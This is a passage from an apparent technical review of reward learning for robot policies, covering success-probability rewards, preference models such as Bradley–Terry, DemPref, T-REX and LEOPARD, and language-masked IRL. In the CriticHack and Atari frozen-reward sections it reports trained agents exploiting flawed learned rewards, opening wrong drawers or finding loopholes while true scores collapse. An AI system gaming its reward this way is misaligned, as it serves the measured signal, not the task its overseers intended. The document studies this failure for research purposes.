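where p(t) is the classifier's probability at step t. This treats every step as a fresh chance. A robot that waits for 50 steps in a state with a probability of 5% therefore reaches 92%, although its parcel is no closer to the door.

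*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using one label per attempt. Its reward model, eVTA0, estimates the probability that the attempt will eventually succeed, given everything observed so far. At the last step, the training target is the recorded label. At every earlier step, the target is the model's own estimate for the next step, so training passes the label's information back to earlier steps.

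Suppose the delivery robot, starting from the hall, reaches a dry corridor 80% of the time and slides into mud otherwise. It succeeds in 90% of attempts from the corridor and 30% from the mud. The estimated chance of success from the hall is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. Reaching the corridor raises the estimate by 0.12 and sliding into the mud lowers it by 0.48. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes average to zero, so a rise means that the attempt is going better than the policy's attempts do on average from the previous state.

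Wu and colleagues prove that this backward procedure recovers the true probabilities in the ideal case. In practice, eVTA0 receives only a window of recent images, so it can lack information about earlier events, such as whether someone has scanned the parcel. The probabilities are also specific to the policy that produced the attempts, so they go out of date as that policy improves.

The policy's reward at each step is the estimated probability of success minus 1, which doesn't always favour the most reliable behaviour. A hurried route of 5 steps with a success probability of 0.8 throughout gets a total reward of −1, while a careful route of 20 steps at 0.9 gets −2. Rewarding the change in probability would avoid this, because the changes over an attempt add up to the outcome minus the starting probability.

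On LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, eVTA0 raised the success rate by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points on four groups of tasks over 6,400 practice episodes. On the group with the longest tasks, the gain was 10.8 points, whereas training on the success label alone lowered the rate by 1.4 points. Training on Robometer, a general reward model built from more than a million robot trajectories, lowered it by 13.8 points. On real robots, updating eVTA0 as the policy changed gave success rates 8 to 12 points higher than keeping it fixed, with the same data.

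The title's "demonstration-free" applies only to the reward model. The LIBERO policy had already learned from 40 demonstrations before this training began.

### Comparing successful and failed attempts

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, keep the original success reward and add a bonus for behaviour that is more common in successful attempts:

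bonus = λ × log(w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a))

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the frequencies of a state and action at a given step among past successes and past failures, λ sets the size of the bonus, and a limit keeps the logarithm from becoming extreme. A classifier that distinguishes successful attempts from failed ones gives the ratio of the two frequencies, so the learner doesn't need to estimate them separately. The 40 good steps before a dropped parcel earn no bonus or penalty if they are equally common in successes and failures.

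By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the odds of success after that state and action divided by the overall odds of success. If 20% of all attempts succeed, the overall odds are 0.25. If 50% of the attempts that pass through the doorway at a given step succeed, their odds are 1, so the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is 1.39. The bonus is therefore another form of the success probability that eVTA0 estimates.

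Tsao and colleagues prove that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged when actions have predictable results. The proof assumes that the robot can repeat any past success, which isn't true of a lucky slide across a slippery tile. The method roughly doubled the speed of fine-tuning for π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, and also helped on real robots. It closely resembles adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which compares expert demonstrations with all of the learner's attempts. The method uses the robot's own successes in place of those demonstrations, so it doesn't need an expert, provided the robot sometimes succeeds.

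### Learning from successes only

*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses no failure data. A model trained on videos of successful robot and human manipulation takes four recent frames and the instruction, and predicts how the scene should change over the next half second. The reward compares the predicted change with the actual one, each expressed as a vector in the model's internal representation of images. It multiplies the cosine of the angle between the vectors by a factor m, which is 1 when they have the same length and falls towards 0 as their lengths diverge, then subtracts 0.3 × (1 − m). A movement in the right direction at half the expected length scores 0.35, standing still scores −0.3, and moving the right distance in the opposite direction scores −1.

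On 400 real-robot trajectories, Dream2Reward scored a random success above a random failure 95% of the time, compared with 93% for Robometer. But 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, and all 166 failures came from a trained policy. A model that detected only whether a human was controlling the robot, and otherwise guessed, would also reach 93%.

The training results are better evidence. In a simulated microwave-closing task, Zhang and colleagues took the 20% of training checkpoints with the highest learned reward and found that the robot succeeded 100% of the time with Dream2Reward and 0.5% of the time with Robo-Dopamine, a model that scores progress. They tested only two such tasks, both of which involve closing something. Since Dream2Reward predicts one change for each situation, an equally good movement in a different direction would also score low.

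### Staging the failures

*DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) produces failures deliberately. In a simulator, a motion planner directs a robot to reach for an object, grasp it, lift it, move it and put it down. The program then disturbs some attempts, for example by shifting the grasp so that the gripper misses the object or by turning off collision avoidance. Because the program controls when each disturbance happens, it can label every step with a progress score that drops after the failure. Together with existing robot data, these attempts make up a dataset of 27,000 episodes.

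DenseReward's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.230 for the next best model. The comparison favours DenseReward because the other models hadn't trained on its labelling scheme.

In reinforcement learning, Fang and colleagues add the model's score to the simulator's true success reward of 1. They scale the scores to total at most about 1 over an episode, so a robot that hovers near the goal for an entire episode can earn nearly as much as one that succeeds early. In simulation, the combination performed at least as well as the success reward alone.

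### Asking a vision-language model whether the task is done

A general vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can judge success without any robot training. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that such models are better at deciding whether a task is finished than at grading its progress. In a tap-closing task, a model judged 42% of images correctly when it saw only the current image, and 100% when it also saw reference images of the task.

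The model's accuracy depended on how closely the robot's pose matched an expert's. With similar poses, it classified every success and failure correctly. With very different poses, it accepted 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures, so its answers carried no information about which attempts had succeeded.

The method, VLMeg, therefore controls which images the model sees. A video generator, adapted with a few expert videos, generates a video of a successful attempt from the current starting position. If the robot never reaches a state that resembles the end of this video, VLMeg counts the attempt as a failure without consulting the model. Otherwise, the model judges only the image from the attempt that most resembles the end of the video. VLMeg also rewards the robot for following the generated video, since a new policy would rarely reach a state worth judging. It outperformed five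 other reward models on 12 simulated tasks and three real ones, each time starting from an untrained policy.

Because VLMeg judges the most similar image, it may miss a later failure, such as the robot knocking a cup off a shelf after placing it there. It can also reject a success that looks unlike the expert's.

The methods differ in where they still use demonstrations.

| Method | What the reward learns from | Use of demonstrations | Main assumption |
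| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VICE with questions | Images of success, the policy's own states, a person's answers | None | The images and answers cover the ways to succeed |
| eVTA0 | Labelled attempts | Train the starting policy | New attempts resemble the recorded ones |
| Success visitation matching | Labelled attempts | Train the starting policy | The robot can repeat past successes |
| Dream2Reward | Videos of success | Supply the reward | Successful movements from a given situation are similar |
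| DenseReward | Staged failures, successes and existing robot data | Train the starting policy and part of the reward model | Staged failures resemble real ones |
| VLMeg | A general model's existing knowledge | Supply reference images and guide exploration | A finished task looks like the reference |

### False successes that accuracy tests miss

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods and tests 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. When the best evaluators scored finished attempts at the same task, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete in at least three quarters of cases, while a random choice would have been right in fewer than half.

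The survey also measured how often a failed attempt scored at least as high as a typical success. It used failures that look like success, such as wiping the table without removing the stain or putting an object in the wrong place. Half or more of these failures scored that high with three of the models, but few did with others, including Robometer. None of the evaluators could indicate that the camera view hid the outcome.

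A model with a low rate of such errors can still be unsafe to train against. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to open the middle of three drawers while the upper one was already partly open. Before the experiment, it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer instead in 14.1%. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training with different rewards.

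| Reward | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True success signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |

An engineer who watched only the success rate would have concluded that all three rewards worked. The problem also appeared on a real robot, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the true signal.

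Robometer's overall accuracy also didn't reveal its weakness on wrong-drawer failures. The probability that it scored a random success above a random failure was 0.85. For wrong-drawer failures alone, the probability was 0.54, barely better than chance, but these made up only 17% of the failures. Robometer scored successes above the other failures, which were mostly attempts that achieved little, about 91% of the time.

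Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that penalises departures from the initial policy. The best policy multiplies the initial probability of each attempt by exp(score/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt had the average score for its outcome and τ were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both would replace attempts that achieve little, even though successes score slightly higher than wrong-drawer failures.

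This suggests testing before training by running the initial policy, labelling its attempts, and checking whether any kind of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. The test was correct in all nine of the paper's studies, seven of them predicted in advance. It needs at most 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run uses 5,040.

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, and Robometer scores the new images. Successes then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. A real robot can't restore the scene this way, but policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward also made fewer wrong-drawer errors on the real robot.

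### Mistakes and retries

Many reward models learn progress from time, labelling step t of a successful T-step demonstration with t/T. Suppose a demonstrator places the first of two blocks at step 50 of a 100-step demonstration. In a second demonstration, they also place the first block at step 50, but later drop the second block and finish at step 160. The first block's placement then gets 0.31 instead of 0.50 because of a later mistake. A drop at step 80 would get 0.50, the same label as the correct placement in the first demonstration.

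A common test of these models hides the problem because it measures whether scores rise over time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by outputting the elapsed time. When they tested models on their own videos, which include lost progress, no model detected it reliably.

Qin and colleagues ask people to mark the moment when a demonstrator begins to correct a mistake. Their model, ReTVL, learns that the value should be lower near this moment than shortly before or after it. It valued the earlier state above the mistake in 74% of comparisons, while Robometer did so in 9%. Both models were nearly perfect on the usual test of whether scores rise. Qin and colleagues then used the values to give less weight to mistakes when imitating flawed demonstrations. This approach averaged 80% success on four real tasks, compared with 63% for a time-based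 value model and 41% for ordinary behavioural cloning.

A success probability can handle retries without such marks, because it falls when the robot drops a block and rises when the robot picks it up again. But if the policy nearly always recovers, dropping the block barely changes the probability, even when the owner would much rather the robot didn't drop things.

### What a correct label leaves out

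Even a perfect success label doesn't record how the robot succeeded. Luo and colleagues also counted all attempts that opened a wrong drawer, including those that opened the right one too. With the true success signal, these attempts rose by 5.0 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6. The other 3.4 points came from successful attempts in which the robot also opened a wrong drawer. These figures are uncertain, but nothing in the training signal discouraged the behaviour.

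The label also omits any penalties the robot incurs along the way. Suppose the delivery robot succeeds on 95% of trips through the mud and 94% of trips by the dry route. A reward of 1 for success favours the muddy route. Under the owner's true reward, the muddy route is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and the dry route 0.94, so the robot gives up about half a point per trip to gain one percentage point of success.

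Labels can still narrow the feasible set. Suppose the muddy delivery is labelled a success and staying put a failure, and the learner infers that the delivery is worth more. With a = 1, the mud weight must then lie between −1 and 0, just as it would if the owner had stated a preference between the two. (A stricter reading, on which every success is worth more than every failure, can exclude the true reward.) This range doesn't determine whether the robot should make a delivery across three muddy cells. At b = −0.1 the trip is worth 0.7 points and the robot should go, while at the true value of −0.5 it loses half a point and the robot should stay. Labelling more dry and muddy deliveries as successes wouldn't settle this, because both get the same label.

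## What do preferences between behaviours add?

A preference can rank two deliveries that would both be labelled "success", and it can show how much mud outweighs a delivery. Suppose the owner of the delivery robot watches it deliver across three muddy cells and watches it stay put, and prefers staying put. With a = 1, the reward for the three-cell trip must be at most 0, so 1 + 3b ≤ 0 and b is at most −1/3. The owner's earlier preference for a delivery through one muddy cell keeps b at −1 or above.

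### The Bradley–Terry model

People's answers don't follow the reward perfectly, so most methods treat them as noisy. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model from 1952, in which the probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

where R is the return. This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options and β = 1. Only the difference in return matters. If A and B are equally good, the probability is 0.5. A lead of one point raises it to 0.73 and a lead of three points to 0.95. To learn a reward, we look for the one that makes the recorded answers most probable.

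Under the true weights, the three-cell trip is worth −0.5, so the owner prefers staying put 62% of the time. With b = −0.1, the trip would be worth 0.7 and the owner would prefer staying put only 33% of the time. One answer in favour of staying put therefore shifts the odds towards the true weight by a factor of 1.9.

Demonstrations of the best behaviour contain no information about the order of two imperfect ones. The dry route beats both a muddy delivery and staying put, so recordings of it can't show which of those two is better, and the muddy room offers only those two. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) makes the general point that even unlimited expert data can't put all trajectories in order, whereas preferences can. (Theorists have also proved that unlimited comparisons constrain the reward more than unlimited demonstrations do.)

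Learning a reward from preferences alone is slow because each comparison gives at most one bit of information. Researchers have combined preferences with demonstrations by using the two in sequence, by ranking the demonstrations, and by fitting one reward function to all the data at once.

### Imitation first, then comparisons

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used a four-step procedure to train agents to play nine video games without access to the score.

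1. Train a policy to imitate an expert's recorded games.
2. Run this policy and ask an annotator to compare pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long.
3. Fit a neural-network reward to the answers with the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. Train the policy on this reward, while collecting comparisons of its new behaviour and refitting the reward.

In the basic version, the demonstrations affect the policy but not the reward. An optional step also uses them to train the reward. A program pairs clips from the imitating policy with clips from the expert and labels the expert's clip as better.

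In most runs, the annotator was a program that compared the true scores of the two clips. With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. It surpassed human performance in Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone couldn't have done. The clearest exception was Private Eye, where adding comparisons badly hurt performance unless the expert's clips were also used to train the reward.

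Demonstrations helped most in games that require long exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. An agent that explores at random produces similar clips, so an annotator has little to choose between. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one playthrough, was enough for a clear improvement. In Enduro, where the expert played poorly, the demonstrations made the results worse.

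Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether the learned reward model could train a new agent without further updates. They froze the model from their most successful run of each game and trained an agent on it from scratch. The new agent never did significantly better than the original. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, because it found loopholes that kept increasing the predicted reward while the game score collapsed.

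The frozen reward model was trained on comparisons of the first agent's behaviour, and the new agent behaved in ways those comparisons did not cover. When training and annotation continue together, such behaviour soon appears in the clips and the annotator can mark it as worse, much as VICE's updated classifier stops rewarding false successes. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen models. However, the annotator must be able to recognise the problem in a clip of less than two seconds.

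### Demonstrations as a prior

Robots can't collect thousands of comparisons as cheaply as video games can. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, therefore use demonstrations to form a rough belief about the reward weights and then choose questions that refine it. They call the method DemPref. If w is the list of weights and Φ the total feature counts of the demonstrations, the starting belief is

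belief(w) ∝ exp(β · w · Φ)

with the overall size of w capped at 1. Each answer then multiplies the belief by the probability of that answer under w.

This formula leaves out Z, the sum over alternative trajectories, which also depends on the weights. Leaving it out makes the computation easy but loses information. The dry route has one delivery and no mud, so its contribution is exp(β · a), which favours a large a but is the same for b = −0.5 and b = 0.5. The full maximum-entropy formula would favour the negative value, because it compares the dry route with the muddy one. DemPref has to learn the sign of b from the questions.

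An earlier rule for choosing questions picked the pair of trajectories whose answer the robot was least able to predict. Bıyık and colleagues, who extended DemPref, prove that showing the same trajectory twice is a perfect question by this standard, although the answer can't teach the robot anything. They instead maximise

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty if the reward were known

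Suppose the robot considers b = −0.5 and b = −3 equally likely and asks a person to choose between a muddy delivery and staying put. Its uncertainty about the answer is 0.95 bits, of which 0.74 would remain on average even if it knew b, because people answer noisily, so the information gain is 0.21 bits. For two identical videos, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Test participants also found questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. The robot stops asking when the best remaining question would burden the person more than the answer would help.

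Palan and colleagues had another remedy for poor questions, which was to include the demonstration as a third option beside the two generated trajectories. Whichever option the person liked best became the third option in the next question, so the person always had at least one sensible behaviour to choose.

Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration carries the same information whenever the robot receives it, but a robot that already has it can choose a better question. The proof is sound for a single question, but for a series it assumes that choosing the most informative question each time gives the most informative series, which isn't always true.

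In simulation, one demonstration saved many questions. The table shows how many questions each learner needed to estimate the weights equally well.

| Task | With one demonstration | Without demonstrations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 10 | 35 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 10 | 20 |

Three demonstrations worked better than one for the spacecraft, but worse for the robot arm. Good demonstrations are hard to produce for the arm, and several poor ones made the robot confident in the wrong weights, which it then had to correct using the answers to the preference questions.

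A study with 15 people and a real robot arm tested the learned rewards in layouts that differed from those used in training. The arm had to reach a goal while avoiding a block and staying low. Each person trained it once with ordinary IRL, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 questions. People judged the DemPref robot significantly better at the task. The IRL robot often didn't try to reach the goal. In several cases it had learned too large a penalty for being near the block, the same error as b = −3 in the muddy room, and in one test layout the block was closer to the arm than in training.

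The comparison doesn't isolate the value of preferences, because many participants struggled to steer the arm and the IRL robot depended entirely on their steering. Participants didn't find DemPref easier to use than IRL, and generating each question took about 45 seconds.

### Ranking the demonstrations

Comparisons can also come from the demonstrations themselves. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) require only that the demonstrations be ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trains a reward to give higher-ranked demonstrations higher returns. A ranking is evidence against the all-zero reward, which gives every comparison a probability of 0.5 and so fits worse than any reward that orders the demonstrations correctly.

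T-REX doesn't assume that the demonstrations are good. Suppose three trips cross three, two and one muddy cells, and the owner ranks them in that order from worst to best. A negative weight on mud explains the ranking, and the best policy under that weight crosses no mud, even though every demonstration crossed some.

A handful of demonstrations gives few pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the demonstrations into pieces. For simulated running robots, they drew 5,000 pairs of 50-step pieces from as few as nine trajectories, and gave each piece the rank of its trajectory. This mislabels some pairs, since a piece of the best trip may contain that trip's only muddy cell while a piece of the worst trip is dry. Over many pairs, the correct labels should outnumber the wrong ones. The trained agents often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

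This extrapolation works only if the qualities that separate good demonstrations from bad ones keep improving the behaviour beyond the best demonstration. The running tasks suit this assumption because the goal is to move forward as fast as possible. The ranking in those tasks also came from the true returns of an agent at different stages of training, whereas a person would have to judge the returns by eye. If the cleaner trips also followed more of the blue strip, a reward for blue would explain the ranking just as well as a penalty for mud would.

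### One likelihood for everything

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* presents a method that fits a single reward to preferences and demonstrations together. LEOPARD (Learning Estimated Objectives from Preferences And Ranked Demonstrations) turns each piece of feedback into a partial order, a ranking in which some pairs may have no order. For every trajectory τ in such an order, it uses the probability of choosing τ from a set that contains τ and everything ranked below it:

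P(τ) = exp(β · R(τ)) / (exp(β · R(τ)) + Σ exp(β · R(τ′)))

where the sum runs over every τ′ below τ. The likelihood of all the feedback is the product of these probabilities.

A preference places only one trajectory below τ, so the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. A successful demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done so far and above any demonstration the user ranked lower, while a failed one ranks below everything the agent has done.

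Suppose the agent has produced one muddy delivery and one run in which it didn't move. With the owner's true weights and β = 1, the formula gives a demonstration of the dry route a probability of 0.51, the same as under the maximum-entropy model. The probabilities match because the agent has tried every alternative. In a larger environment, LEOPARD avoids an enormous sum over all possible trajectories by summing only over recorded ones.

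Training alternates between fitting the reward and improving the policy, with new comparisons in each round. The old feedback stays in the likelihood throughout.

The method comes with a guarantee about the training loss, the negative logarithm of the likelihood. If the loss is at most ε, then for every pair in which the feedback ranks one trajectory above another,

R(better) − R(worse) > −(1/β) · log(e^ε − 1)

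At ε = log 2 (about 0.69), the right-hand side is zero, so the reward orders every such pair correctly. With β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the better trajectory's reward is more than 2.25 points higher than the other's.

Two simpler ways of combining the feedback lack this property. Suppose the user demonstrates an excellent behaviour and a mediocre one and ranks them, while the agent still behaves badly. Both likelihoods can be high when the excellent behaviour scores well, even if the mediocre one scores below the agent's bad behaviour. An agent that has to learn the mediocre behaviour before the excellent one would then keep behaving badly.

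The guarantee is hard to use with real answers. The loss adds up over all the feedback, so with 1,000 comparisons, a total of 0.69 requires the recorded answers to have an average probability of about 99.9%. If someone answers the same question both ways, those two answers alone add at least 1.39. The guarantee also covers only pairs that the feedback ranks, so it doesn't rule out loopholes elsewhere.

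### What LEOPARD's tests found

The experiments used four simulated tasks with 16 random seeds each. The agent controls a running robot in Half Cheetah and Ant, crosses a grid with a cliff along the shortest path in Cliff Walking, and must land a spacecraft safely in Lunar Lander. All the feedback was synthetic. A program answered comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise, and agents trained on the true reward supplied the demonstrations.

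One competitor was the sequential pipeline, which fits a reward to the demonstrations by IRL and then fine-tunes it on preferences. The other, from *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences* (AILP), adds preferences to a classifier that distinguishes the agent from the demonstrator. The table gives the average true reward at the end of training, with each competitor at its best setting. The last column shows IRL with twice as many demonstrations and no preferences.

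| Task | LEOPARD | IRL, then preferences | AILP | IRL, demonstrations only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half Cheetah | 5,650 | 1,540 | 25 | 1,790 |
| Cliff Walking | 670 | 1 | −172 | 849 |
| Lunar Lander | −140 | −1,720 | −684 | −159 |
| Ant | 2,630 | −766 | 150 | 1,780 |

LEOPARD beat both competitors on every task when all three used preferences and demonstrations. It also received a ranking of the demonstrations, which the others couldn't use, and this may explain part of its lead. The Cliff Walking averages leave out runs with extreme losses, including two of LEOPARD's 16.

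These scores may also understate AILP's performance, because the experiments omitted its procedures for early exploration and for choosing comparisons. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapted AILP to generate difficult traffic for training a simulated car. The crash rate was 0.291 when the preferences were updated to reflect the car's current driving. Another method, which kept the same preference pairs from the start, had a crash rate of 0.378, worse than the 0.344 from training on recorded traffic alone. Like the frozen-reward test, this result suggests that old comparisons become less useful as the policy changes, although the two preference methods also differ in other ways.

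A further experiment kept the overall feedback budget the same and varied the mixture.

| Feedback given to LEOPARD | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| Successful demonstrations | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| Preferences and successful demonstrations | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Successful and failed demonstrations | 2,870 | 883 | −169 | 754 |
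| All three | 3,640 | 514 | −120 | 1,580 |

No mixture was best on every task. Replacing half of the successful demonstrations with preferences raised the average on two tasks and lowered it on the other two, but most of these changes were within statistical noise. Including failed demonstrations coincided with the best result on Cliff Walking, where a fall is heavily penalised, but with poor results on the running tasks. The case for adding preferences is therefore weaker here than in the Atari games, probably because the demonstrators had trained on the true reward and left little for preferences to correct.

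### When the agent catches up with the demonstrator

LEOPARD ranks successful demonstrations above the agent's current and future behaviour. This ranking becomes wrong once the agent is as good as the demonstrator. VICE has a similar problem when it uses the robot's real successes as negative examples.

Ranking demonstrations above the agent's trajectories does no harm when the agent copies a demonstration exactly, because the reward model has to give identical trajectories identical scores, but it causes a problem when the agent's trajectory is better. Suppose the demonstrator drove through the mud and the agent later discovers the dry route. Ranking the demonstration higher implies a + b > a, where a is the total reward for the dry trip and b is the reward for mud, so b would have to be positive.

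A comparison can counter the false ranking, but the agent's own trips may outweigh it. Suppose the data are the muddy demonstration, n dry trips by the agent, and one answer from the owner preferring dry to muddy. With β = 1, the most likely mud weight is half the natural logarithm of n. This weight is 0 after one dry trip and 1.15 after ten, so the reward gets worse as the agent repeats the right behaviour. LEOPARD reweights the different kinds of feedback, so its numbers would differ. The guarantee doesn't help, since a low loss would only ensure that the reward reproduces the false ranking.

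The experiments barely tested this assumption because the demonstrations came from the best of several agents trained on the true reward. Ibarz and colleagues limited the risk by ranking the expert's clips only above clips from the initial imitation policy. Even so, these automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout, where the expert hadn't used the best strategy of tunnelling behind the wall. T-REX avoids the problem because it compares demonstrations only with one another.

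### What later training can erase

The sequential pipeline has the opposite weakness, because it can lose what it learned from the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator always steers around a vase and the IRL stage learns a penalty for touching it. If the later comparisons are all about mud, nothing in the fine-tuning preserves the penalty, and adjusting a neural network's predictions about mud may also change its predictions about the vase. The LEOPARD paper also warns that strong regularisation, which pulls a model towards simple predictions, can erase such knowledge.

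On all four tasks, the pipeline scored lower than IRL on demonstrations alone, by more than 2,500 points on Ant. This is consistent with forgetting, but the pipeline also had only half as many demonstrations, so a lack of data could explain the lower scores too.

A system that learns from demonstrations first can retain what they taught it while it learns from preferences. DemPref multiplies the likelihood of each answer into a belief that already includes the demonstrations, so an answer about mud leaves the evidence about the vase intact. The Atari agents stored the expert's games in memory and kept training on them.

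### People who don't judge by summed reward

All these methods assume that people compare trajectories by adding up the reward in each. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simulated delivery vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination.

Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the destination that pick up a coin, and another shows three moves towards it. The rewards sum to −2 and −3, so Bradley–Terry predicts that people will prefer the coin clip 73% of the time. But the coin clip leaves the vehicle six moves further from the destination than the other clip does, so its final score will be 5 points lower even if it drives perfectly from then on. Someone who judges the quality of the decisions will prefer the direct clip. A learner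 that assumes people compare summed reward can fit this preference only by giving coins a negative value.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared two models of how people choose between clips, one based on summed reward and the other on regret. A clip's regret is how much its moves reduce the best final score still possible. They taught participants the true reward, asked them to compare clips, and counted how many answers each model predicted. They then tried to get people to answer more as one model or the other predicts. Each pair of figures in the table shows the share of answers the model predicted without and with the intervention.

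| Intervention | Summed reward | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Display the relevant quantity beside each clip | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Train people to use it | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Train people, then test them in a new environment | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Change only the wording of the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Without any intervention, regret predicted people's answers better than summed reward did in every experiment. Showing people the regret or summed reward of each path had a large effect on their answers, but this requires knowing the true reward, which is unknown in real reward learning. Changing the wording of the question is easier. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people towards summed reward, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no clear effect, perhaps because people were already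 judging that way. The first experiment had about 40 participants per group, and the others had only nine or ten.

Most of the interventions also improved the learned reward. The exception was training people to use summed reward, which made their answers more predictable but the learned reward worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of summed reward. For example, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but each ordinary move then earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the best policy is to drive around forever. People can therefore follow the assumed model faithfully, and the learner can still end up with a reward that doesn't fit the task.

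A related problem arose in the Atari experiments. Ibarz and colleagues told human annotators to judge only the outcomes visible in each clip, but the annotators also rewarded movement in promising directions. Agents trained on the learned reward then got stuck in repetitive behaviour, and in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, human answers worked clearly worse than synthetic ones. Most of the evidence for combining preferences with demonstrations, including all of LEOPARD's results, comes from synthetic answers, which follow the assumed model by construction.

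Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest asking people to compare behaviours both by summed reward and by regret, though they haven't tested this. Summed reward shows that winning a lottery is better than losing one, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. The learner would need to know which question each answer addresses, because a choice between two clips doesn't include the reason for it.

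## What do instructions and explanations in words add?

A person can give the missing reason in words. "I preferred that trip because it stayed out of the mud" rules out the blue strip as the explanation, which dry trips along the strip could not do, however many there were. Words are less useful for setting weights, since "keep out of the mud" fits b = −0.5 and b = −3 equally well. Many methods therefore use language to choose the features, and demonstrations or comparisons to fit the weights.

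### Turning an instruction into a mask

*Masked IRL* learns a single reward function for many different preferences, r(s | ℓ), where s is the state and ℓ is the instruction. In its tests, a robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The state consists of 19 numbers, which give the gripper's position and orientation and the positions of the table, laptop and person. For each demonstration, a language model (GPT-4o) reads the instruction and a description of the state, then creates a mask by marking each number as relevant or irrelevant. For "Stay away from the laptop", the mask should keep only the positions of the gripper and the laptop.

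A hard mask sets the irrelevant numbers to zero, so the reward can't depend on them at all. Masked IRL only penalises the dependence. It minimises

−log P(demonstrations | r) + λ · L_mask

where the first term is the maximum-entropy fit and L_mask is the average over demonstrations of

Σ over states s, Σ over masked numbers j, of |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its j-th number. A reward that ignores the masked numbers has an L_mask of zero.

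Suppose the delivery robot's dry trip takes four steps, all on the blue strip, and the mask correctly covers floor colour. The random amount averages 0.5, so with λ = 10, as in the simulated tests, each unit of weight on blue adds a penalty of 10 × 4 × 0.5 = 20. If we start from the owner's true weights, adding a unit of weight on blue improves the fit to one demonstration by at most 2, which is less than the penalty, so the weight stays at zero.

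If the mask wrongly covers mud, the mask penalty works against the owner. Starting from a = 1 and b = 0, each unit of penalty for mud improves the fit to one dry trip by at most 0.42 but raises the mask term by 20, so the learner ignores the mud. In the paper's formulas, though, the fit adds up over demonstrations while L_mask is an average, so 48 dry trips would start to move b away from zero. With λ = 1, the value for the real robot, five would be enough. With a hard mask, the learner could not correct the mistake however many trips it saw.

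### How much data the masks saved

The simulated users cared about up to five things: the mug's distance from the table, from the laptop, from the person and from the person's face, and how upright the mug was. Each could count for a trajectory, against it or not at all, which gives 242 possible preferences. Training used 40 of these, and fine-tuning used 30 others. The experiments measured how often the learned reward gave the higher score to the better of two unseen trajectories.

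The main baseline received the instruction as an input to the reward but used no mask. It needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations as Masked IRL for comparable accuracy. Hard masks also beat this baseline when they came from the true preference, but they performed poorly when they came from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew, while Masked IRL kept its advantage.

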